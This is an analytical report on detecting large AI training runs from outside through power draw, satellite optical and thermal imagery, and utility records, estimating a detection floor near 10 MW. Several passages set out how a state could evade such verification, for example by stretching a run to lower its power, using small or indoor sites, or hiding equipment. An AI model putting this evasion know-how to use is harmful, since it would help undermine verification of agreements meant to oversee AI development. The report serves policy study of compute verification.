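# How fast algorithmic efficiency gains erode energy-based detection of frontier AI training

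## From training compute to megawatts

Energy-based detection means finding large artificial intelligence (AI) training runs from outside by the electricity they draw and the heat they give off. Developers have usually needed more computation to build a more capable model. Computation takes chips, and chips turn electricity into heat, which the building has to shed. Observers can find a large enough site through satellites, grid data or utility records. Better training methods improve algorithmic efficiency, so a developer can reach the same capability with less computation, and therefore with fewer chips and a smaller power supply. How long detection stays useful depends on how fast efficiency improves. Estimating how long starts with converting computation into megawatts.

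### What a training run is

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model examples (mostly text, for the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), compares the model's predictions with what came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this step until the model has processed trillions of words.

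A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic operations on a chip, used to train it. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, with two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) applied this rule to 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists the same figure. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives a figure of around 10^26 FLOP for recent frontier models, the leading ones of their day.

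Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first phase on a huge and fairly indiscriminate body of data. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to success. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more compute effectively in post-training, so counting only pre-training now misses more than it once did.

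No single chip could perform 10^26 operations in a useful time. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2023, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. It never sustains that speed because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from an electric power research institute, puts it at 30 to 40% for most large runs. At 40%, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Developers therefore split the job among tens of thousands of chips, which run day and night for months. The chips have to combine their results at every step, so they normally sit close together on a very fast network.

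### Why outsiders look for training runs

Governments care about the most capable models mainly because people might misuse them, or because the models might cause harm without adequate control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If such worries grow, states may agree to limit AI development. A state that secretly broke the agreement could gain an advantage over those that kept it, so each party would want a way to check on the others.

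Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine what such checking would involve when the likely violator is a well-resourced state. Their example rule caps the size of a pre-training run. They concede that size is only a proxy for danger, and chose it because the science of judging a model's safety directly is still immature. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish unauthorised training runs from unauthorised data centers, and list energy monitoring and remote sensing among the methods a state can use without the suspect's consent. They expect that an observer could roughly estimate FLOP from the energy reaching a site, though perhaps only well enough to detect large violations.

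Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presents a public database of frontier data centers, built from satellite images and permits and meant for investors and researchers as much as for policymakers. It began with 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide by late 2025.

### The conversion, step by step

The number of chips that a run needs follows from its compute, its length and the speed of the hardware:

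chips = compute / (run time × peak speed × utilisation)

Power is then a multiplication:

power = chips × watts per chip, including cooling and other overhead

In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, an H100 at 40% utilisation performs 8.64 million × 990 trillion × 0.4 operations, which is about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP run of that length needs about 29,000 H100s, which draw 38 megawatts (MW) at 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip. With the same run length, chip and utilisation, power is proportional to training compute, so a 10^25 FLOP run draws about 4 MW and a 10^24 FLOP run about 0.4 MW.

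Power can also be converted back into training compute. A 10 MW site can run about 7,700 H100s, which deliver roughly 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) takes 10 MW as the level below which satellite detection may start to fail.

The 1.3 kW is nearly twice the chip's own rating of 700 watts because other equipment also draws power. According to EPRI, a common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip, including processors, fans and networking. Cooling and power conversion add more, and Epoch AI's hub uses a typical ratio of 1.3 between the power of the whole facility and that of its computing equipment. Servers run on average at around 70% of their rating. Multiplying these three figures gives an average of about 1.16 kW per chip, while EPRI's figure for large clusters at peak is about 1.5 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten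 round to 1 kW. The 10^26 run draws 29 MW at 1 kW per chip and 40% utilisation, but 58 MW at 1.5 kW and 30% utilisation. Even with an exact compute figure, the formula is therefore accurate only to within a factor of about two.

Few sites now consist only of H100s, so analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents, each representing the peak computing speed of one H100. Because the unit measures speed, the power it requires varies by chip. EPRI estimates that Nvidia's later B200 performs about 62% more operations per watt, which would bring an H100-equivalent down to about 0.8 kW. Epoch AI lists the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, or about 1.6 kW per H100-equivalent.

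EPRI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with about 4 × 10^26 FLOP on at least 100,000 H100s in Memphis, at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. For 100,000 H100s, the formula gives a similar power draw, 130 MW, and a run of 117 days. Power also depends heavily on the hardware, as OpenAI's GPT-4 illustrates. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that put the run at around 25,000 of the older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and EPRI puts its power at 22 MW. Training GPT-4 with the same compute, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, on H100s over 100 days would take 8 MW.

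### What published estimates imply

Developers now rarely disclose training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of August 2025, is about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which appears as 10^25.8 in the table on the dashboard *Power & grid demand*. Under this report's standard assumptions (100 days, H100s, 40% utilisation, 1.3 kW per chip), that run would need 19,000 chips and 25 MW. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model of September 2025, is about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which works out to 1,100 chips and 1.4 MW. Both power figures are calculated from compute estimates. EPRI puts the earlier DeepSeek-V3, which used similar compute, at around 3 MW, about what the formula gives for a 50-day run.

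Usable figures for newer models are scarce. The same dashboard lists Composer 2.5, a newer model from the coding company Cursor, at 10^25.6 FLOP, which converts to about 15 MW. In Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings, the largest known run was still xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 190 MW on standard terms. The leading laboratories have released many stronger models since then, so there may be larger runs whose compute isn't known. On the same terms, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need 290,000 H100s and 380 MW. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that a run of that size would need at least 200,000 chips, which is consistent with this estimate if the run lasts nearly five months.

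Estimates of training compute can be far off. When a developer has published neither the model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Epoch AI labels its records "confident" if it expects them to be right within a factor of 3, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within 30. The power estimate is off by the same factor as the compute estimate, so a "confident" 25 MW could be anything from 8 to 75 MW. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI's benchmark method gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 24 MW. Its later figure on the dashboard is 10^26.6 FLOP, about six times as high, which converts to about 150 MW. Epoch AI also made an independent estimate based on the cluster that probably hosted the run, which gave 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, or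 52 to 130 MW.

All these figures cover only the final training run. Experiments and abandoned attempts typically use several times as much compute. A site's power draw can also differ from that of a run, because a large data center often hosts other work at the same time, and a developer can split one run between sites so that each supplies only part of the power.

### Energy and power

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, in watts. Energy is the total it uses over time, in watt-hours. The 10^26 FLOP run above draws 38 MW for 2,400 hours, so it uses about 91,000 megawatt-hours.

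The developer can reduce the power draw by training more slowly. Over 200 days, the run needs half as many chips and 19 MW. Over a full year, it needs 8,000 chips and just over 10 MW. Over 50 days, it draws 76 MW. The total energy is 91,000 megawatt-hours in each case, because each operation uses the same amount of electricity regardless of when it takes place.

Spreading the same training compute over a longer run lowers the power required, so a developer willing to wait can use a smaller cooling plant and grid connection, which makes the site harder to detect. EPRI found that training runs for notable models have grown about 26% longer each year and that frontier runs now exceed 100 days. Beyond that length, it expects diminishing returns and competitive pressure to discourage much further growth. Those are commercial constraints, and a state training a model in secret might accept a delay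 that a company racing its rivals would not, although its methods and chips would still age during the run.

A year of meter readings shows how much energy a site has used in total, which a single satellite image cannot. At 1.3 kW per chip and 40% utilisation, a trillion operations take about 3.3 joules, so total energy sets a rough ceiling on the compute the site has delivered, however slowly. Some or all of that compute may have gone to answering users' questions instead of training.

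### Where laws and proposals draw the line

Legislators and treaty drafters have mostly written their limits in FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties. The European Commission can change this threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines "frontier" models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both laws impose duties on developers and rely on them to report what they have trained.

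Proposals for international agreements go further and would ban training runs above a certain size. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten compared it with other drafts, including those by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre, and Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table converts the limits to megawatts using standard assumptions.

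| Compute | Who draws a line there | H100s for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Proposed bans: Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290,000 | 380 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | 29,000 | 38 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act; proposed ban: Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | Proposed ban: Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^23 FLOP | Proposed ban on post-training: Scher and colleagues | 29 | 38 kW |
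| 10^22 FLOP | Proposed monitoring: Scher and colleagues | 3 | 4 kW |

A 10 MW site would cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 38 days. Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that threshold by mid-2025. Grok 3 was the first known model above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Scher and colleagues propose a ban with a threshold just below the training compute of models that anyone can already download. They estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which correspond to runs of 1.5 to 2 MW.

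Some drafts also limit hardware. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw 21 kW, as much as 17 average American homes on Ostrovsky's figure for household use. At 40% utilisation they reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days (about a week with faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation), but would need five years to reach 10^24. Miotti and colleagues would license computing clusters above 10^17 operations per second and ban them above 10^19; Aguirre would set both thresholds ten times higher. The two bans would apply above about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, which draw 13 and 130 MW. A cap on speed converts directly into power, but a cap on total FLOP converts into energy, so deriving a power figure from it requires assuming how long the run lasts.

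### Two separate questions

The question of whether outsiders can detect frontier training may refer to whether they can detect the largest runs of the day, or to whether a capability first produced by a large, detectable run can later be produced by a run too small to detect. Efficiency gains affect these two questions very differently.

The largest training runs have kept growing despite better algorithms, because developers have used the efficiency gains to train more capable models. EPRI estimates that the power demand of frontier runs has more than doubled each year, and projects that a single run will need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, so a developer who wants the best model still has a strong reason to do a very large training run.

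In their data, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell. Among the major developers, the least training compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell about fiftyfold between early 2023 and early 2025, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. On standard terms, that is a drop from 37 chips to less than one. Neither run would have been detectable, and 15% is a low bar, so the result doesn't show when training a dangerous capability would become undetectable. Closer to the frontier, Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks within six months, and very likely used less training compute.

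## What satellites can see of a data center

Whether outsiders can detect a training run depends partly on what satellite images show of the data center. Optical cameras photograph reflected sunlight, and thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Nearly all published satellite studies of data centers use optical images, which show how much cooling equipment a site has. Thermal images can add evidence that the equipment is running.

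### Optical images

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images with 10 m pixels. A building of 2,000 square metres, roughly the size Koopmanschap and Barten give for a 10 MW facility, covers 20 pixels in these images. An analyst can tell that a building has gone up, but not what it is for. Commercial companies sell much sharper images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the resolution needed to identify a data center's main parts at 50 cm. Prices run from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Counting the small fans on a chiller requires a resolution of 30 cm or better.

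The halls that hold the computers are usually the largest buildings on a site, with flat, pale roofs. From above they look much like warehouses, so analysts study what stands around them. Warehouses have trucks and loading bays along their sides, while data centers have a substation, where transformers reduce the voltage of the grid supply. In the United States the substation is normally an open grey lot with metal frames and cables, but operators in China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) often put theirs indoors. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand beside the hall in rows of narrow boxes. Some sites also generate their main supply with gas turbines, which are larger and have round exhaust stacks.

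Analysts learn the most from cooling equipment. Machinery outside a hall usually has to release the chips' heat into the air. Cooling towers do this by evaporating water, and have a few large fans that can be several metres across. Air-cooled chillers are container-shaped refrigeration units with many small fans. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors but typically need cooling towers outside. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute builds its database, the combination of external cooling, generators and a substation distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

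### From fans to megawatts

To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment, counts the units and measures their fans. It has fitted a statistical model to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Two formulas then give the power:

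IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the maximum draw of the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for the heat that coolers also have to remove from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's maximum power to the IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

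An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, which differ by a factor of about 1.2 at Google. The computers in the building can therefore draw between 175 and 210 MW.

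Converting megawatts to chips involves more guesswork. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site holds, it infers them from the owner's purchases and the opening date. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025 holds Nvidia B200s. It then divides the site's IT power by the power each chip uses, including the chip's share of server and networking power.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had some other reference, such as a chip count, they fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those references, so errors at new sites may be larger.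 It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

For a site estimated at 100 MW, a factor of 1.4 means a range of about 70 to 140 MW. On standard terms, such a site could perform between 1.9 × 10^26 and 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is precise enough to compare with legal thresholds that are a factor of ten apart, and tighter than the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for a "confident" estimate of a model's training compute.

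The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Its model doesn't cover Amazon's standard cloud buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as chips pack more power into each building. It compares several kinds of evidence when it can. It had six estimates of facility power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

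These figures are all capacities. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity. A single photograph rarely shows how much power a site is using, but it can sometimes show that the site is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* page cites coloured streaks on many of the cooling fans as part of the evidence that two buildings at the 133 MW site were running. Satellites typically record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning blade appears in a different place in each colour.

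### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists compared images of two large sites with what companies and a local utility had published about them. The first was under construction in Ajman, UAE. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the site's perimeter and disturbed soil, which fits the announcement. A sharper image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, already showed two fenced construction yards.

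Later announcements matched the images less well. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. According to the report, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April of that year it expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026.

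The second site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, was already running about 200,000 chips, so the analyst tried to identify its equipment. An image from October 2025 shows three substations, gas turbines, backup generators, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The local utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of the substations. The third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred that it could supply another 150 MW. This matched the utility's statement that xAI had requested a second 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. Epoch AI's estimates based on cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW.

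According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. It later received approval for 15 permanent ones, and the October satellite image shows 12.

At both sites, the analyst knew where to look and had documents to compare with the images. For instance, the analyst relied on a published figure for the neighbouring substation to draw the inference about the third one. A secret site would be just as visible from above, but the analyst would have few such documents.

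### How much the images leave out

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI computing infrastructure, questioned how useful satellite images are for tracking the spread of computing power. They argued that analysts can hardly tell from them the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that optical images can't show chips inside a building, but replies that they still provide independent evidence of construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity. The layout of the foundations, visible during construction, may even reveal how many rows of computer racks a hall will hold.

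Epoch AI's results largely answer the objection about power, at least for the capacity of large sites with visible cooling. The objection about chips is harder to answer, because an estimate based on the owner's known purchases would be little use if the owner had bought chips secretly. Images also don't show who is renting the chips, or whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer users' questions. Images can help an inspector list the buildings that could host a 10^26 FLOP run, but the inspector would need other evidence that one had taken place.

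### Thermal images

A thermal camera could help with part of that problem, because idle equipment is cooler than equipment under load. It measures infrared radiation, which analysts convert into a temperature. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) describes the result as a bulk measure of the radiative temperature of the surfaces in view, not of the air. Most of a data center's heat leaves in moving air, which the camera barely registers, so analysts have to infer the heat output from surfaces such as fans, chiller housings and transformers.

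Public satellites have thermal pixels much larger than a small data center. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026) gives a pixel size of 100 m for the American satellites Landsat 8 and 9, which together pass over a given place every eight days. Older Landsats had thermal pixels of 60 or 120 m, according to *The use of spectral indices in environmental monitoring of smouldering coal-waste dumps* (2026). MODIS, an instrument on NASA's Terra satellite, observes most places about once a day, but its pixels are as large as 1,000 m, according to *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025). The sharpest commercial thermal images come from SatVu, a British company whose HotSat satellites have 3.5 m pixels.

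| Satellite | Width of a thermal pixel | Pixels that a 2,000 m² building fills |
|---|---|---|
| Terra (MODIS) | 1,000 m | 0.002 |
| Landsat 4 and 5 | 120 m | 0.14 |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 0.2 |
| Landsat 7 | 60 m | 0.56 |
| HotSat-1 and HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 163 |

Suppose the warm equipment at a 10 MW site covers 500 square metres and is 20 °C hotter than its surroundings. It would raise the average temperature across a 10,000-square-metre Landsat 8 pixel by about 1 °C. A sunlit roof and a lawn can easily differ by more than that, so an analyst could miss the site. At a resolution of 3.5 m, the same equipment would fill about 40 pixels and stand out.

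SatVu has published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. It didn't name the facility, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com article, notes that the town is home to the Riot Platforms mine, which draws 700 MW. According to SatVu, the image shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards are in use and which are dormant. Like AI data centers, bitcoin mines run chips around the clock and turn almost all their electricity into heat. Rockdale is an easy case, though, because the Riot mine draws 70 times as much power as a 10 MW site and its location was public.

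Few high-resolution thermal images exist. ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1* records that the first satellite operated only from June to December 2023, taking images by day and night. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirms that the Rockdale image dates from before the satellite's camera failed. HotSat-2 followed on 30 March 2026. Its first published images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia, but no data centers.

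SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), which markets the images to investors, claims they can show when a new data center starts up, often days or weeks before any public announcement, but doesn't give a minimum site size. There appears to be no published measurement of the smallest data center heat load that a satellite has detected, so nobody outside government has a well-tested minimum, in megawatts, for thermal detection.

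The closest published research concerns cooling towers at suspected weapons sites. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes software developed for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that estimates a tower's heat output from a thermal image. The software starts with an assumed temperature for the water entering the tower, calculates how warm the tower would appear, and adjusts the assumed temperature until the result matches the image. It then calculates the heat output from the change in energy of the air or water passing through the tower. The analyst also has to know the air temperature and humidity, and know or estimate the water flow.

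Aleman and Garrett report that towers at suspected sites often seem to shed far less heat than they were designed to, and run for long periods with their fans off. Data on such low loads were scarce, so the agency paid for measurements at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear complex, in 2004 and 2005. The thermal images in the *2004 Savannah River Cooling Tower Collection (U)* came from helicopters, which fly far closer than a satellite. In *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, infrared images clearly tracked the falling temperature of a nuclear plant's plume as one of the plant's reactors shut down. Estimates of the plume's volume from video were less accurate, typically 20 to 30% too large and in one case double the true volume. Such a reactor sheds more than 2,000 MW of heat, so these results don't show that the method would work at 10 MW.

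Weather and season also affect what a thermal camera can pick out. Cloud blocks infrared as well as visible light, although SatVu markets its monitoring as working "regardless of weather". On clear days, the sun can heat roofs and car parks until they are as warm as working machinery. Comparing day and night images helps, because sun-warmed surfaces cool after dark while a data center keeps producing heat. A World Meteorological Organization database lists HotSat-2 as crossing the equator at noon, which implies a second crossing around midnight.

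A data center should stand out more clearly from its surroundings in cold weather. The coal-waste study used Landsat images of snow-covered ground in freezing weather to estimate surface temperatures above smouldering waste. In summer, a data center's cooling equipment works harder, but its surroundings are warmer too. Even a clear hot spot at night may not be a data center, since bakeries, foundries and ordinary factories also give off heat around the clock.

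### The evidence for a threshold near 10 MW

Most of the evidence on the smallest data center satellites can detect therefore comes from optical images. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the limit is near 10 MW, because smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. The table shows their comparison with American commercial buildings, along with training compute under standard assumptions.

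| Facility power | Training compute in 100 days | Usual cooling equipment | Share of US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1 MW | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
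| 100 kW | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | Small packaged cooling units | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |

Cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center needs 2,000 square metres of space, and towers become common at about nine times that size, so a row of them beside the building looks unusual. At 1 MW, equipment makers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers, which analysts also see on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kW, the whole data center fits in a 12 m container, and nothing outside distinguishes it from a building with ordinary air conditioning.

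The change between 10 MW and 1 MW may be less abrupt than this suggests. By these figures, only 3% of commercial buildings have central chillers, the same share as have cooling towers among buildings below 18,500 square metres. Not every large AI site uses towers. The buildings at Abilene each draw well over 100 MW and have air-cooled chillers. A typical chiller removes about 1 MW of heat, so a 10 MW site that used them would need around ten. Ten chillers beside a small building would also look unusual, while one or two would not. Amazon's standard buildings, by contrast, have no obvious fans outside, though their tens of thousands of chips probably draw more than 10 MW.

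Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one test of the threshold, a classifier Joshua Clymer published in 2025 that picks out data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the total sample size or the number of larger sites.

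Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A program that could find half of all sites that small would miss all four about one time in 16. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so this classifier could begin to fail anywhere in that range. Where it fails matters because, under standard assumptions, a 3.2 MW site could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training in 100 days, roughly twice the estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

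Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this one open study, which showed that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller ones can't. They add that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might find smaller sites. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility, and deliberate concealment raises the threshold. In their judgement, nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 to 100 MW, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

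### Confirming a site and searching a country

Recognising a data center in a satellite image is much easier than finding one whose location is unknown. Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news report, a database or a social media post. Visual search can work over an area the size of a county. After learning that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

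Other researchers have used images mainly to check addresses they already had. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used them to confirm that each listed location fell on a building that could plausibly be a large data center. Some images may have been out of date, and companies are building so fast that the newest sites may not appear.

Searching a whole country takes far more images. At $15 per square kilometre, the bottom of the price range, imaging an area the size of China once would cost about $144 million. Images sharp enough to count fans may cost much more. Covering the same area in thermal images would take 600,000 of SatVu's 16-square-kilometre scenes. A government with its own satellites wouldn't pay those prices, and it could skip land without roads or power lines.

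Construction makes large new sites easier to find. In Epoch AI's data, sites took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt, long enough for Sentinel-2 to capture many free images of cleared land and rising buildings. A small data center in an existing building may involve no visible construction.

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even hyperscale sites, which it defines as at least 50 to 100 MW, without some prior knowledge of their location, because the buildings can look too generic. It regards automated detection as mostly conceptual so far. Clymer's classifier suggests that the technique is somewhat further along, but the published account doesn't report how often it mistook ordinary buildings for data centers. In a national search, that error rate matters as much as the share of real sites found. Among five million buildings,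 a program that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would produce 5,000 false alarms, and one that wrongly flagged one in 100 would produce 50,000. Analysts would have to check each false alarm against sharper images or other records.

Epoch AI's coverage gives some idea of how much public sources can reveal. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still wrote that Epoch AI had located 15% of the world's AI chips, but that figure was for its original 13 sites. Its *AI Data Centers* page listed 75 sites by 4 August 2026, and by late November it covered 96, with a combined facility power of 19.6 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

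The other half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and is still extending its coverage outside the United States. It also acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW are missing, and that together they could hold a significant share of the world's AI computing. The 96 sites average about 200 MW, enough on standard terms to train a model the size of Grok 4 in 100 days. Epoch AI's record is therefore good evidence that outsiders can locate sites big enough for the largest known training runs, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can locate sites near 10 MW.

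## What grid data and utility records can show

An electricity meter measures a small data center as accurately as a large one. Utility records could therefore extend detection below 10 MW, where detection by satellite images may start to fail. Recognising a data center in the records is hard, because many other customers use electricity in the same way. The searcher also needs access to the records, which a rival state is unlikely to give.

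### Who holds the records

Utilities, the companies that deliver electricity to customers, have the most detailed data. A utility records each customer's address, connection size and electricity use, often measured every 15 minutes or every hour. Grid operators, which run the regional high-voltage network, mostly see total demand at each substation, although very large customers may connect to their network directly.

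In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states, while the states oversee retail sales. Data centers have long counted as retail customers (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*), so federal agencies have known relatively little about them. Local records can also be hard to get. Private contracts with utilities often conceal how much electricity large cryptocurrency mines use, according to Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington*.

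Published national statistics are far too coarse to reveal a single data center. Average US demand is about 450,000 MW, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), and a 10 MW site would add 0.002% to that. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have used China's energy consumption to argue that its reported growth was exaggerated. That method can reveal a discrepancy across a whole economy, but one data center's demand is too small a share of the total to detect.

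### The size at which a new load has to be reported

Data centers have grown so fast that American authorities spent 2025 and 2026 writing rules for "large loads". The rules are meant to keep the grid stable and decide who pays for upgrades, but they also create records that an investigator could use. A customer who applies for a large connection has to tell the grid operator where the site will be and how much power it will need, usually well before it opens.

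In October 2025, the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider common rules for loads above about 20 MW, according to FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*. FERC's June 2026 orders set the threshold at 50 MW for customers connected above 69 kilovolts. The orders required six regional grid operators, which together serve nearly two-thirds of the country's load, to each justify or revise their rules for studying such customers.

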